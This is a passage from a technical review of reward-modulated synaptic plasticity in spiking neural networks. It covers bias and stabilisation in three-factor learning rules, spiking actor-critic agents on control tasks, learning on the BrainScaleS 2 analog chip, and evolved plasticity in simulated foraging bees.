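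People also find some interleaved tasks hard. *A model of perceptual learning, biases, and roving* (Higgins and Sprekeler, 2017) describes experiments in which volunteers apparently could not learn to judge whether a line was divided in the middle when several versions of the task alternated at random. Herzog and colleagues had attributed this to an unsupervised bias in 2012, but Higgins and Sprekeler found that more realistic features in the model tend to counteract the bias. In *Stimulus Roving and Flankers Affect Perceptual Learning of Contrast Discrimination* (Chen, Sanayei and Thiele, 2014), macaques trained to compare contrasts got much worse when the stimuli began to vary from trial to trial, but they did improve with practice.

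### When a bias does little harm

Some tasks tolerate a bias or even benefit from it. In Izhikevich's first task, the aim was to strengthen one synapse and weaken the rest. Frémaux and Gerstner point out that the bias weakened the rest, because H was slightly negative on average and the reward was never negative. All weights therefore drifted down except the one whose spike pairs earned the reward. They add that such a rule can learn in a few trials, because a single update usually goes in the right direction. Covariance rules typically need thousands of trials, because their updates go in the right direction only on average.

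Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied a network that chooses between two options by comparing two noisy signals, each passing through its own synapse. The rule subtracts a fraction α of the mean reward and a fraction β of the mean activity, which leaves a bias of

(1 − α)(1 − β) × E[reward] × E[activity]

Subtracting either the mean activity or the mean reward completely removes the bias, and subtracting 90 per cent of both leaves 1 per cent of it. When Loewenstein subtracted 90 per cent of the mean activity and none of the mean reward, a previously steady weight began to grow linearly.

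With a hard limit on the weights, both grew to the same maximum, and the choice became random. With a soft limit, where a weight decays more as it grows, the synapse for the better option stayed slightly stronger. The network then chose each option nearly in proportion to the reward earned from it, as animals often do. This choice was robust to the bias because it depended on the difference between the two weights, and the bias raised both. Frémaux and colleagues' neurons were not protected in this way, because a drift in their weights directly changed when they fired.

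### Reward learning with the bias left in

An animal also has to learn from experiences that bring no reward, so removing every unsupervised change may be undesirable. STDP occurs without dopamine in cultured hippocampal cells. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, asked how reward could raise a neuron's firing rate while unsupervised learning continued.

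A neuron's firing rate stays stable when its potentiation and depression cancel at the normal dopamine level. In classical R-STDP, dopamine multiplies both by the same factor, so they still cancel when dopamine rises. If each is 1 at baseline and dopamine doubles them, the net change is 2 − 2 = 0, and reward has no effect on the firing rate.

Kerr and colleagues therefore gave potentiation and depression separate traces, as Gurney and colleagues later did, and made dopamine's effect on each linear, with its own slope. If dopamine raises potentiation to 1.5 and lowers depression to 0.5, the net change is 1 and the weights grow. In their main model, depression increases with the weight, so it eventually balances potentiation and the neuron settles at a higher firing rate. In general, this requires reward to increase potentiation by a larger proportion than depression. Data from hippocampal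 cultures meet this condition, because dopamine there strengthens potentiation and turns depression into potentiation.

The new rule was tested on the same monkey experiment that Legenstein and colleagues used, with a rewarded neuron that received 10,000 inputs. Classical R-STDP did not raise the neuron's firing rate, but the new rule did. The effect was much larger when 2,000 of the inputs were inhibitory, which made the neuron fire irregularly. A neuron that fires at regular intervals is silent just after each spike, when the reward signal is highest, so its spikes rarely coincide with high reward.

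A comparison with R-max showed what the bias contributes. Kerr and colleagues rewarded the simulations for 45 minutes, then stopped the rewards in some and continued them in others. Under their rule, the firing rate returned to its original level when rewards stopped and levelled off when rewards continued, as it does in animals. Under R-max, the firing rate neither returned to its original level nor levelled off. R-max learned so much faster that the researchers had to make its learning rate 60 times smaller for the comparison.

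Kerr and colleagues' result is a limited counterexample to the view that R-STDP always needs a critic. As in Legenstein and colleagues' model, the reward pulses left the mean of M unchanged, so the model never had to estimate an expected reward. The task also required only changes in firing rates. Kerr and colleagues expect the rule to work in more complex tasks if the effect of reward is strong enough, but they did not test this.

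### Growth that feeds itself

The R-max neuron in that comparison had no bias, yet its firing rate did not level off, so removing the bias leaves a second danger. When a Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse, the receiving neuron fires more, which strengthens the synapse again. With a constant input of 1, an output equal to the weight w and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies w by 1.01, so the weight doubles about every 70 steps. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a loudspeaker whose sound feeds back into the microphone.

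The simplest remedy is to bound each weight, as Legenstein and colleagues did, but this doesn't limit the total weight. If every synapse can grow by 50 per cent and all of them do, the neuron's activity will probably reach pathological levels. Hard bounds also lose information, because once two synapses reach the maximum, you can't tell from their weights which was more useful.

Ehsani and Cheng use **normalisation**, which rescales synaptic weights to a fixed total. This makes synapses compete, so each new memory weakens older ones even if nothing has contradicted them. It also requires a sum over many synapses. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026), networks that controlled a simulated running robot performed best with a form of normalisation that scales weights by the largest one. Limiting the size of each update worked less well because a tight limit held back learning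 and a loose one let the weights diverge.

**Oja's rule** builds the limit into each update:

Δw = η (x y − y² w)

The first term is Hebbian, and the second is a decay that grows with the square of the output. With x = 1 and y = w, the change is η(w − w³). A weight of 0.5 grows by 0.375η, a weight of 2 shrinks by 6η, and a weight of 1 does not change. With many inputs, the squares of the weights eventually sum to 1.

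The decay affects every synapse of an active neuron, even those with silent inputs, so the neuron gradually stops responding to inputs that have become rare. A single neuron also learns only one pattern, the direction in which its inputs vary most. For several neurons to learn different patterns, each neuron's decay has to include the outputs and weights of the others. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) computes this part of the decay centrally. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) rejects a similar extension because a real synapse would not have the information it requires. In the robot networks, Oja's rule kept the weights bounded, but they remained large and fluctuated, and the robot ran less well than with normalisation.

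**The BCM rule**, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, uses a threshold θ instead of a decay:

Δw = η x y (y − θ), with θ = ȳ²/κ

Here ȳ is a running average of the output and κ is the target rate. Outputs above the threshold θ strengthen active synapses, and outputs below it weaken them. With a target of 5 spikes per second, a neuron that steadily fires at 10 has a threshold of 20, so its synapses weaken. At a steady 5, the threshold is also 5 and nothing changes. The square is essential because if θ were equal to ȳ, any steady rate would leave the weights unchanged. Silent inputs keep their weights, which protects memories better than Oja's decay does, but the neuron has to maintain an average, which takes time.

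Adding reward to these rules creates a new problem. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) defines a reward-modulated BCM rule in which reward multiplies the whole update. If M can be negative, this reverses the brake together with the learning. In the example for Oja's rule, M = −1 makes a weight of 2 grow by 6η instead of shrinking. Even if M is unrelated to the neuron's activity and averages zero, the brake averages zero too, because it is part of the unsupervised term that the baseline removes. A rule with a signed M therefore needs a brake outside the product:

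Δw = η M x y − λ y² w

where λ sets the strength of the decay. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) has a similar structure without reward, with one term for the covariance of activities and a separate Oja term. The cost is that the decay continues when M is zero, so the agent keeps forgetting while it learns nothing.

### How fast the brake has to act

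The best-known biological brake on Hebbian plasticity is homeostasis, which returns a neuron's firing rate to its usual level over hours or days. One form, synaptic scaling, multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor, which preserves their ratios and much of what the neuron has learned. But homeostasis is much slower than Hebbian plasticity, which changes weights within seconds to minutes.

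Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, simulated 25,000 neurons for up to 24 hours of biological time. Each neuron adjusted the strength of depression according to a running average of its own firing rate. The network stayed stable only if this average covered seconds to minutes. With a longer average, firing exploded within an hour, and with a very short one, the network sometimes fell silent. The exact limit depends on the network, and Zenke and Gerstner think any published figure could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10. Even allowing for that error, most known forms of homeostasis are too slow. *Models of Metaplasticity* reports a related problem across many models, where the weights oscillate if the stabilizing mechanism is much slower than Hebbian learning.

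A mechanism that stabilizes firing can erase memories if it acts too quickly. Zenke and Gerstner simulated a neuron with 40 inputs whose activity rose from time to time and 400 that stayed at a constant low rate. When the BCM threshold took an hour to adjust, all weights ran to their limits. A threshold that adjusted in ten seconds kept firing under control, but it left the 40 informative inputs with weaker synapses than the rest because it counteracted their strong signals.

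Zenke and Gerstner propose keeping a neuron's activity within a range instead of at a single target. One fast process weakens synapses when the neuron fires very strongly, another strengthens them when activity is very low, and neither acts in between. The neuron can then remain selective for a stimulus whether it occurs every minute or once a year. However, this adds two processes that need tuning, and the one that acts at low activity is still hypothetical.

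Zenke and colleagues suggest that a third factor, such as the modulator signal, could also help stabilise a network by switching plasticity on only briefly. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* notes that models which need fast homeostasis typically assume that plasticity never stops, whereas neuromodulators regulate it closely in the brain. In Zenke and colleagues' analysis, stability depends on the ratio between the speeds of homeostasis and plasticity. If plasticity were on for 1 per cent of the time, in short and widely spaced periods, Hebbian growth would be 100 times slower on average, and homeostasis that had to act within a minute could take 100 minutes. A long unbroken period of reward would remove this advantage.

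## How well do spiking agents learn control tasks with these rules?

An agent balancing a pole benefits from a modulator signal at every moment, which a critic trained by TD learning can supply. Potjans, Morrison and Diesmann (2009), in *A Spiking Neural Network Model of an Actor-Critic Learning Agent*, built both the critic and the actor from spiking neurons. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, then replaced time steps with continuous time, so position, action and reward all vary continuously.

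### How spikes carry value and error

In the 2013 model, place cells spread over a grid tell the network where the agent is. They excite 100 critic neurons, whose average firing rate ρ represents the value of the agent's position:

V = νρ + V₀

Here ν converts spikes per second into units of reward, and V₀ is the value when all critic neurons are silent. For example, if ν = 0.1 and V₀ = −1, a rate of 15 spikes per second represents a value of 0.5. A negative V₀ lets the population predict punishment even though firing rates cannot be negative.

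The agent has to estimate the rate ρ from spikes. Each spike adds to the estimate a small, smooth bump that rises with a time constant of 50 milliseconds and decays with one of 200 milliseconds. Averaging over 100 neurons smooths the estimate further.

In continuous time, the TD error becomes

δ(t) = r(t) + dV/dt − V/τᵣ

where τᵣ is the time constant of discounting, typically a few seconds. This is the earlier formula with very short steps: over a step of length Δ, the discount factor γ is about 1 − Δ/τᵣ. Suppose τᵣ is 4 seconds, the present value is 0.5 and no reward is coming in. The prediction is consistent only if the value is growing by 0.5/4 = 0.125 per second, as it should when the agent is approaching its goal. If the value grows by 0.2 per second, δ is +0.075. If it stays flat, δ is −0.125.

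Because both V and its rate of change depend on the same bumps, the program can compute δ directly from the spikes. Each critic spike raises δ for about 90 milliseconds, while its bump is rising, and lowers it afterwards. The model has no neurons that do this calculation, but Frémaux and colleagues suggest that a circuit could do it with direct excitation and slightly delayed inhibition from the same source, since the difference between a signal and its delayed copy shows how fast the signal is changing.

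The program then broadcasts δ to every plastic synapse, where the weight changes by

dw/dt = ηδe

The trace e records input spikes that arrived shortly before the receiving neuron fired, and it lasts a few hundred milliseconds. Frémaux and colleagues call this rule TD-LTP because the trace contains only the strengthening half of STDP, long-term potentiation (LTP). TD-STDP adds the weakening half, which makes it R-STDP with δ in place of the reward.

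The same rule trains both parts of the agent. In the critic, a positive δ means the value estimate was too low, so the rule strengthens the synapses that have just made critic neurons fire. This raises the value of the places the agent has just passed. In the actor, a positive δ strengthens the synapses that produced the latest movement. The trace in a standard critic depends only on the input's activity, but here the critic neuron must also have fired. This requirement follows from the assumption that a neuron's firing rate grows exponentially with its voltage.

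The actor is a ring of neurons, each representing a direction of movement. Neighbours on the ring excite one another and inhibit the rest, so only one bump of activity survives, and its position sets the agent's direction. In an untrained agent, the bump forms at random and drifts, which serves as exploration. The bump also keeps the neurons for other directions silent, so δ cannot credit them for a movement they did not cause.

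A TD-modulated rule can work where R-STDP failed without an accurate baseline because each place cell fires in one small area and each actor neuron represents one direction. A synapse whose two neurons fired together therefore corresponds to a particular state and action, so a single positive δ is good evidence that the synapse should grow. R-max does not require neurons to represent specific states or actions, but it learns more slowly.

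### Mazes and pendulums

Frémaux and colleagues first tested the critic alone, on a straight track along which the agent always ran to the reward. At first the value rose just before the reward, then it rose at earlier and earlier points, and its average over trials 30 to 50 matched the theoretical curve. Noise from individual spikes hid this backward shift in the error δ, though it was clear in the value. The researchers suggest that such noise could be why recordings of dopamine neurons had not shown the error moving gradually back from reward to cue.

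The full agent then had to find a goal in a simulated Morris water maze, a pool in which rats search for a hidden platform. It started from one of four places, and a U-shaped barrier blocked the direct route from three of them. TD-LTP agents learned to reach the goal reliably within tens of trials, comparable to real animals, and TD-STDP agents were only slightly slower. R-max agents without a critic made no visible progress in that time, and giving the R-max actor a TD error from a working critic hardly helped.

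Two pendulum tasks were harder. In the acrobot task, the agent controls a weak motor at the middle joint of a double pendulum and has to swing the tip above a certain height. Trained agents typically took twice as long as a near-optimal controller, though the best came close to it. In the cart-pole swing-up, the agent pushes a cart along a rail to raise a hanging pole and then keep it upright. The median of 20 agents needed about 3,500 trials to reach 100 successes, each meaning it kept the pole up for more than ten seconds. A non-spiking actor-critic did slightly better.

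For the swing-up, Frémaux and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as recent reward rose, so the agent combined an error signal with a slowly changing gain. Noise in the actor's spikes still disrupted the fine control the task requires. *A Closed-Loop Toolchain for Neural Network Simulations of Learning Autonomous Agents* describes a later version of the same design that avoids this noise by replacing the spiking neurons with neurons that transmit graded rates.

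The number of place cells needed is another limit, because it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten cells cover each dimension, a two-dimensional maze needs 100 cells, a pendulum described by two positions and two speeds needs 10,000, and a robot with ten such variables needs ten billion.

### A dopamine signal with a floor

These agents broadcast δ as a number with no lower limit, but a dopamine neuron's firing rate can rise much further above its resting level than it can fall below it. Potjans, Diesmann and Morrison (2011), in *An Imperfect Dopaminergic Error Signal Can Drive Temporal-Difference Learning*, gave a spiking actor-critic a signal with this asymmetry. With sparse positive rewards, the network learned as fast as the corresponding conventional TD algorithm. It did worse when rewards could be positive or negative, and it failed completely when all rewards were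 negative.

Frémaux and colleagues argue that a compressed dopamine signal is good enough because learning works as long as δ has the right sign, but this holds only if outcomes are predictable. Suppose a state leads to a reward of 1 or a loss of 1 with equal probability, so its true value is zero. If the signal cannot fall below −0.25, the agent's estimate settles at 0.75, where good outcomes give a signal of +0.25 and bad ones give −0.25. Each error has the right sign, but the estimate is still far too high. A designer can avoid this problem by broadcasting the full negative range, which adds no overhead in software.

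### Choosing between left and right

Small random variations in the actor's activity are enough to learn from in a maze, where a slightly different course gives a slightly different result. But many tasks offer only a few separate actions, such as pushing left or right. If the agent always takes the action whose neurons fire most, small variations rarely change its choice. Averaging over a population makes such changes even rarer, because the noise in the average of 20 independent neurons is only 22 per cent of the noise in one neuron.

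In Chung and Kozma's *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-modulated TD-STDP* (2020), each action has its own group of actor neurons. A softmax rule turns the groups' average firing rates into probabilities, and the agent samples an action from them.

The random draw creates a new problem. If both groups fire equally and the agent happens to push left with good results, plain TD-STDP strengthens the synapses of both groups. Chung and Kozma solved this by feeding the choice back to the actor. Each synapse carries a second trace, q, which takes in the ordinary trace multiplied by

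A − p

where A is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and p is the probability that the action had. The weight then changes by ηδq. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and the agent pushes right. The factor is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 for the right group and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 for the left group. If the push turns out well, synapses onto the right group grow and those onto the left group shrink. Had the agent pushed left, the factors would have been only +0.3 and −0.3, because a likely choice calls for less correction. The same idea underlies e-prop, a rule that another group developed independently at about the same time.

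Chung and Kozma tested the agent on two standard problems, CartPole and LunarLander, and compared it with a simple non-spiking actor-critic of similar size. In CartPole, the pole starts upright, and the agent has to keep it from falling for 500 steps, or ten seconds. In LunarLander, the agent has four actions, and a score of 200 counts as a good landing. The figures are mean numbers of episodes over ten runs.

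| | CartPole: first perfect episode | CartPole: solved | LunarLander: first score of 200 | LunarLander: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking agent | 57 | 170 | 384 | 2,575 |
| Non-spiking agent | 181 | 302 | 503 | 1,295 |

CartPole counts as solved after 100 perfect episodes in a row, and the spiking agent made its last mistake around episode 70. Without the feedback, it could not keep the pole up for one second. LunarLander requires an average score of 200 over 100 episodes. There, the agent first succeeded sooner but needed twice as many episodes to become reliable.

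The CartPole result is good, but the comparison agent used a textbook algorithm, not the best available. The spiking agent also received 81 ready-made features calculated from the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, so it had to learn only one layer of weights. Most of its neurons fired more than 200 times a second, far faster than typical neurons in the brain. When Chung and Kozma lowered the average rate to between 50 and 70 times a second, the agent took 251 episodes to solve CartPole, still fewer than the non-spiking agent needed.

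Despite the rule's name, both tests set the weakening half of STDP to zero, so the agent used a form of TD-LTP. This agrees with the maze results, in which the weakening half made little difference. LunarLander also required a term that keeps the action probabilities from becoming too extreme. Without it, the agent almost stopped using the do-nothing action within a few hundred episodes and got stuck with a poor strategy.

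### Learning only from failure

*Spark* (Franco and Gershenson, February 2026) presents a software framework for simulating spiking networks on graphics processors and demonstrates it with a CartPole agent that has no critic. The agent has one population of neurons for pushing left and another for pushing right, each with 256 excitatory and 64 inhibitory neurons. The populations inhibit each other, and the more active one determines the direction of the push.

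The weights change by STDP multiplied by a modulator signal, M. While the pole is up, M stays at a small constant, so the network keeps changing through unsupervised learning. When the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, M becomes

M(t) = −√(N/500) × exp(−t/τ)

where N is a running average of how many steps the agent lasts and t is the time since the failure. The network runs for one extra step of 50 milliseconds with the last observation as input, and M does its work then. If the agent has been lasting 20 steps on average, M starts at −0.2. At an average of 405 steps, it starts at −0.9.

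Franco and Gershenson say that the square root factor stabilises trained agents by preventing small mistakes from driving learning, and that agents can learn without it. As printed, however, the formula gives a failure more weight as the agent improves.

The two populations also receive different signals instead of a single broadcast. The population whose action the designers want to suppress receives M, while the other receives a weak signal of the opposite sign. The designers' program thus does part of the credit assignment, which the feedback trace does in Chung and Kozma's agent. Franco and Gershenson acknowledge that their method is limited to tasks for which someone can design such a signal by hand, and suggest that a critic could replace it.

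They trained 25 agents for 1,000 episodes each and then tested them for 250 more with the weights frozen:

| Agents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 16 | Perfect score, stable after about 40 to 80 episodes |
| 3 | Stable only after more than 500 episodes |
| 6 | Not stable within 1,000 episodes |

The nine slower agents still did better than chance, and most usually lasted more than 200 steps. The agents differed only in their random starting weights, so those weights determined whether learning took a minute or failed altogether. With 25 agents, the long-run share of fast learners could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 80 per cent.

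Franco and Gershenson suspect that learning CartPole in 40 to 80 episodes is the fastest on record, compared with 100 to 200 for modern deep reinforcement learning. But their range leaves out the nine agents that were slow or never settled, whereas Chung and Kozma's figure of about 70 episodes before the last mistake is an average over all their runs. Chung and Kozma's agent also weakens the claim that Spark's is the first spiking network to solve the task properly through plasticity alone.

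### Communities of neurons

The actors in these agents pass activity forward from input to output, except for inhibition between competing actions. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) instead tried networks with many internal connections, grouped into communities. One community receives the input, each action has its own, and others, called latent communities, have no fixed task. The agent chooses the action whose community is most active.

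Their rule, Map-STDP, changes each weight by the sum of three terms:

ΔW = ηδe − λM*(x − x̄)c − ε(d − 1)πW/d

The agent learns the task through the first term, which multiplies the global TD error, δ, by an eligibility trace that depends on the chosen action, much like Chung and Kozma's.

The second term keeps activity inside communities. x is 1 for a synapse that leads out of its community and 0 otherwise. The average x̄ is the share of the sending neuron's influence that has recently left the community, and c is how many extra spikes the synapse caused. M* is a second modulator signal, shared by every synapse from the same community. It comes from a formula for the shortest code that describes a path through a network. Describing a step out of a community takes extra bits, and M* is the number of extra bits per unit of activity that leaves.

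For instance, if a community produces 30 per cent of all spikes and has a leak of 0.1 per step, out of a total of 0.2 for the whole network, then M* is log₂(0.2 × 0.4/0.1²) = 3 bits. With λ = 0.05, x̄ = 0.2 and c = 1, a synapse leading out of the community loses 0.05 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.12, and one that stays inside gains 0.05 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Connections from the input community are exempt because the term would otherwise cut the actions off from the input.

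The third term limits growth by pulling the sending neuron's total output weight, d, back towards 1. Here π is the neuron's share of all spikes. The error δ does not multiply this term, so a negative error cannot reverse its effect and cause growth, whereas it can in a reward-modulated BCM rule.

Ramavarapu and colleagues first tested small stand-alone agents on CartPole, with 20 random seeds for each combination of neuron model and network. The table gives the average number of steps per episode (maximum 500) over 1,500 training episodes. The first and last columns show results with the second term switched off.

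| Neuron model | Loosely separated communities | Full three-term rule | Completely separated communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 194 | 276 | 271 |
| Branching | 117 | 204 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 103 | 168 | 196 |

The second term added 65 to 87 steps compared with loose communities, but removing the connections between communities did about as well or better. None of the 60 spiking runs with the full rule solved the task, which required an average of 475 steps over 100 episodes. A version without spikes solved it in 55 of 60 runs, so most of the loss came from the spiking neurons, not the learning rule.

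The latent communities did little computing. When Ramavarapu and colleagues cut the direct connections from the input to the action communities, the agents' performance fell to roughly chance. Cutting only the latent communities' output often changed nothing and sometimes improved the score. The latent communities mostly acted as a drain, limiting how much activity reached the actions.

The better results came from adding action communities, without latent communities, to Chung and Kozma's actor-critic. Each version again had 20 seeds. On CartPole, the average score during training was 25 to 45 steps higher than with the original feed-forward network. All 60 of the new networks reached the maximum of 500 after training, so the gain was in learning speed. On LunarLander, where a score of 200 means a good landing, the new networks scored 36 to 41 points higher than the original after 10,000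 episodes. On Acrobot, a version of the double-pendulum task, they only matched the original network.

Modularity does not fully explain these gains. On LunarLander, all three ways of forming communities worked equally well. In the version with loose communities, learning broke them up. The share of internal connection weight that stayed within a community fell from 77 to 31 per cent, but the agent performed no worse. The recurrent connections may therefore matter more on this task than the borders between communities. On Acrobot, however, complete separation helped most.

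### Spiking agents trained by gradients

Most spiking agents for harder control tasks learn through surrogate gradients instead of reward-modulated plasticity. A surrogate gradient replaces the undefined derivative of a spike with a smooth curve, so that backpropagation can calculate how each weight affected the result. *Improving performance in SNN-based deep reinforcement learning via transition-aware embeddings* describes a common hybrid for continuous movements, in which the actor has spiking neurons and the critic is a conventional deep network.

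Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, tested this design on Bipedal Walker, where a simulated two-legged robot has to cross a stretch of ground. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards the agent for varying its choices, but replaced its actor with a spiking network and kept its two critics conventional. Training used backpropagation through time, which records the network's activity at each time step and then passes errors backward through the whole record. Nothing in this method resembles a dopamine signal, because each weight receives its own correction.

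A run counted as successful if the trained agent scored at least 300 points. Each result comes from ten seeds.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Mean score, spiking | Mean score, conventional | Successful runs, spiking | Successful runs, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 274 | 225 | 70% | 80% |
| 200 | 197 | 260 | 60% | 80% |
| 128 | 211 | 159 | 70% | 60% |
| 64 | 27 | 42 | 10% | 10% |

Hunter and colleagues found no significant difference between the spiking and conventional actors and conclude that they are practically equivalent. Ten seeds are too few to support that conclusion. A single run accounts for the difference between 70 and 80 per cent, and scores within most groups varied by more than 130 points, so the study would have missed a moderate disadvantage for the spiking actor. Training the spiking actor took 61 minutes on average, compared with 21 for the conventional actor,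 because an ordinary computer has to simulate the spiking neurons step by step.

Bipedal Walker is harder than CartPole or LunarLander, and none of the agents with reward-modulated plasticity described here attempted anything like it. This is the clearest gap between reward-modulated plasticity and gradient training, but its size is unknown because the agents differ in more than their learning rule. The gradient-trained walker has conventional critics, a store of past experience, and hidden layers that learn their own features, while Chung and Kozma's agent depends on features chosen in advance. A fair test would give the same spiking network the same inputs and critic, and change only the learning rule. None of these studies did that. Chung and Kozma's comparison is the closest, but their gradient-trained agent was not spiking.

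Until someone runs such a test, the results suggest only that a local rule with a good critic learns CartPole at least as fast as a simple gradient method, but needs about twice as many episodes to become reliable on LunarLander. There is no comparable result for walking.

### Learning on an analog chip

The practical case for local rules is stronger in hardware. A three-factor rule needs only the information available at the synapse and one broadcast number, whereas backpropagation through time needs a record of the whole network's activity. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, can therefore apply three-factor rules while running.

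In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2019), Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues used R-STDP on a prototype of BrainScaleS 2, a chip from Heidelberg University. It has 32 analog neurons and 1,024 synapses. The voltages and currents in these circuits follow the same equations as a model neuron but run 1,000 times faster than biology. Each synapse has a sensor that measures how closely its input and output spikes follow one another and stores the result as an electric charge, which serves as the eligibility trace. A small digital processor on the same chip reads the traces, updates the weights and simulates the game.

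The game was a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to stay under a moving ball. The field has 32 columns. In each round, the input for the ball's column sends 20 spikes to all 32 neurons, and the neuron that fires most often determines the column towards which the paddle moves. An exact hit earns a reward of 1, and each column of error costs 0.3, down to zero for a miss of four columns or more. The weights then change by

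Δw = β(R − R̄ₖ)e

where R is the reward and R̄ₖ is its running average for ball column k. The processor thus keeps 32 separate baselines, which prevents the bias that arises when tasks with different rewards share one average. If the average for a column is 0.4 and the paddle aims one column off, the reward is 0.7 and the modulator signal is +0.3.

The chip played without outside help after its initial set-up. After 50,000 rounds, which took 25 seconds, it aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93 per cent of the columns. But the reward came immediately after each choice, so the chip did not have to solve the distal reward problem or learn values for a sequence of states.

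Noise in the chip's analog circuits helped it learn. The same input produced slightly different numbers of spikes each time, so the chip tried different columns without a separate mechanism for exploration. A software simulation with noise-free neurons never did better than chance. When Wunderlich and colleagues added random current to each simulated neuron, the simulation learned faster than the chip and reached a higher score.

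### Learning around faulty parts

Manufacturing also creates small, permanent differences between the neurons on a chip, so some need stronger input than others to fire. Engineers usually correct this by calibrating each circuit, which takes time and has to be repeated for every chip. With R-STDP, the weights adapted to the differences. For wrong actions, learning pushed each synapse just below the strength at which its neuron would fire, so neurons harder to excite kept stronger weights. The correlation between these weights and the neurons' thresholds was 0.76.

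Wunderlich and colleagues tested whether this adaptation mattered by training a network and then randomly reassigning its action units to different physical neurons, with the weights unchanged. They did this 100 times, without calibrating the neurons' time constants individually.

| Condition | Columns in which the paddle could catch the ball |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 85% |
| Same weights, neurons shuffled | 47% |
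| After 50,000 more rounds of learning | 81% |

The drop to 47 per cent also points to a risk in training a network on a computer and then copying it to a chip. Weights that suit one set of analog neurons can fail on another, and the network cannot adapt unless the chip can learn. Calibration still helped chips that could learn. In a separate comparison, those with calibrated time constants reached 93 per cent and uncalibrated ones 80 per cent. The settings for the neurons and sensors transferred well between chips, and all nine combinations of three chips and three sets of settings learned the game.

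### Speed and energy

A round took 0.4 milliseconds on the chip and about 50 milliseconds in the software simulation, which ran on one core of an Intel desktop processor. Running 50,000 rounds took 25 seconds on the chip and 40 minutes in the simulation. Most of the difference came from an unoptimised script for the weight updates. For the neural activity alone, the chip took 0.22 milliseconds and the simulation took 1.2 milliseconds without noise or 4.3 with it, making the chip between 5 and 20 times faster.

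The energy advantage was larger. The chip drew 57 milliwatts and used about 23 microjoules per round, including learning and the game. The processor used at least 29 millijoules for the neural activity alone, over 1,000 times as much, but it was simulating a spiking network. A conventional program could play this version of Pong with a 32-entry table, using a tiny fraction of the energy of that simulation, so the result does not show that spiking hardware is the most energy-efficient way to solve the task.

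Larger networks should favour the chip, because its speed does not depend on how many neurons it has, while a simulation slows as the network grows. Digital neuromorphic machines typically run no faster than biological neurons. Wunderlich and colleagues cite, as an example, Mikaitis and colleagues (2018), who reproduced Izhikevich's conditioning experiment in real time on SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small digital processors. Wunderlich and colleagues also name TD-STDP as a suitable rule for a full-size BrainScaleS 2 system, since it can handle sparse rewards and actions that affect what happens next.

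The three agents from 2026 all ran on conventional computers. Ramavarapu and colleagues estimated energy use by counting the spikes that crossed effective synapses for each decision. Hunter and colleagues designed their actor for neuromorphic chips, but reported no energy figures because their measurements on a conventional computer were inconsistent.

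## Can evolution find out when a network should be plastic?

The designers of these spiking agents decided in advance what the modulator signal M would carry and which synapses would receive it. An evolutionary algorithm, like those Doya and others used to tune metaparameters, can determine both instead. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews two decades of work on this approach.

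Evolving a plastic network involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network's weights change with experience over one lifetime. In the outer loop, the algorithm changes the genome, a list of numbers that describes the network at birth. The genome can set the starting weights, the wiring, the rule for changing weights, and which neurons emit the modulatory signal M. Offspring inherit the genome but not what their parents learned.

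The earliest experiments evolved only the rule. In 1990 Chalmers gave networks a signal containing the correct answer, and a fifth of the evolutionary runs rediscovered the delta rule, a standard method that changes each weight in proportion to the output's error. Later work on reward often used a more general template:

Δw = M × η (A x y + B x + C y + D)

As before, x is the sender's activity and y is the receiver's. The algorithm sets the learning rate η and the coefficients A to D. If A is 1 and B, C and D are 0, this is the simple Hebbian rule multiplied by M. The B, C and D terms let a weight change when only one of its neurons is active, or when neither is.

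### The life of a simulated bee

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved learning rules for simulated bees that forage among blue and yellow flowers. Each bee lives for 100 flights. On each flight, it descends from a random point above the field, and at every step its network determines whether it keeps going or turns in a new random direction. When the bee lands, it drinks any nectar it finds.

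One colour of flower always gives 0.7 microlitres of nectar. The other gives 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.2. A bee cannot inherit the right preference, because which colour starts out better is random in each generation and the colours swap roles once during the middle half of the bee's life.

Each generation has 100 bees with 28 genes each. Fifteen genes describe the network at birth and 13 describe how it learns, including four on-off genes that let activity in one part of the network gate plasticity in another. At the end of each generation, the program draws 50 pairs of parents, favouring bees that gathered more nectar. Each pair has two offspring with a mixture of the parents' genes and some random mutations. A run of 500 generations simulates 50,000 bees and five million flights.

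Five of the ten runs produced bees that learned from reward. In these runs, nectar intake jumped twice. The first jump, which also occurred in the failed runs, came when the bees stopped landing on bare ground. The second came when eight genes for wiring and gating reached the right settings almost together. Bees missing only one or two of these settings were still unsuccessful, so the search had few intermediate steps to build on.

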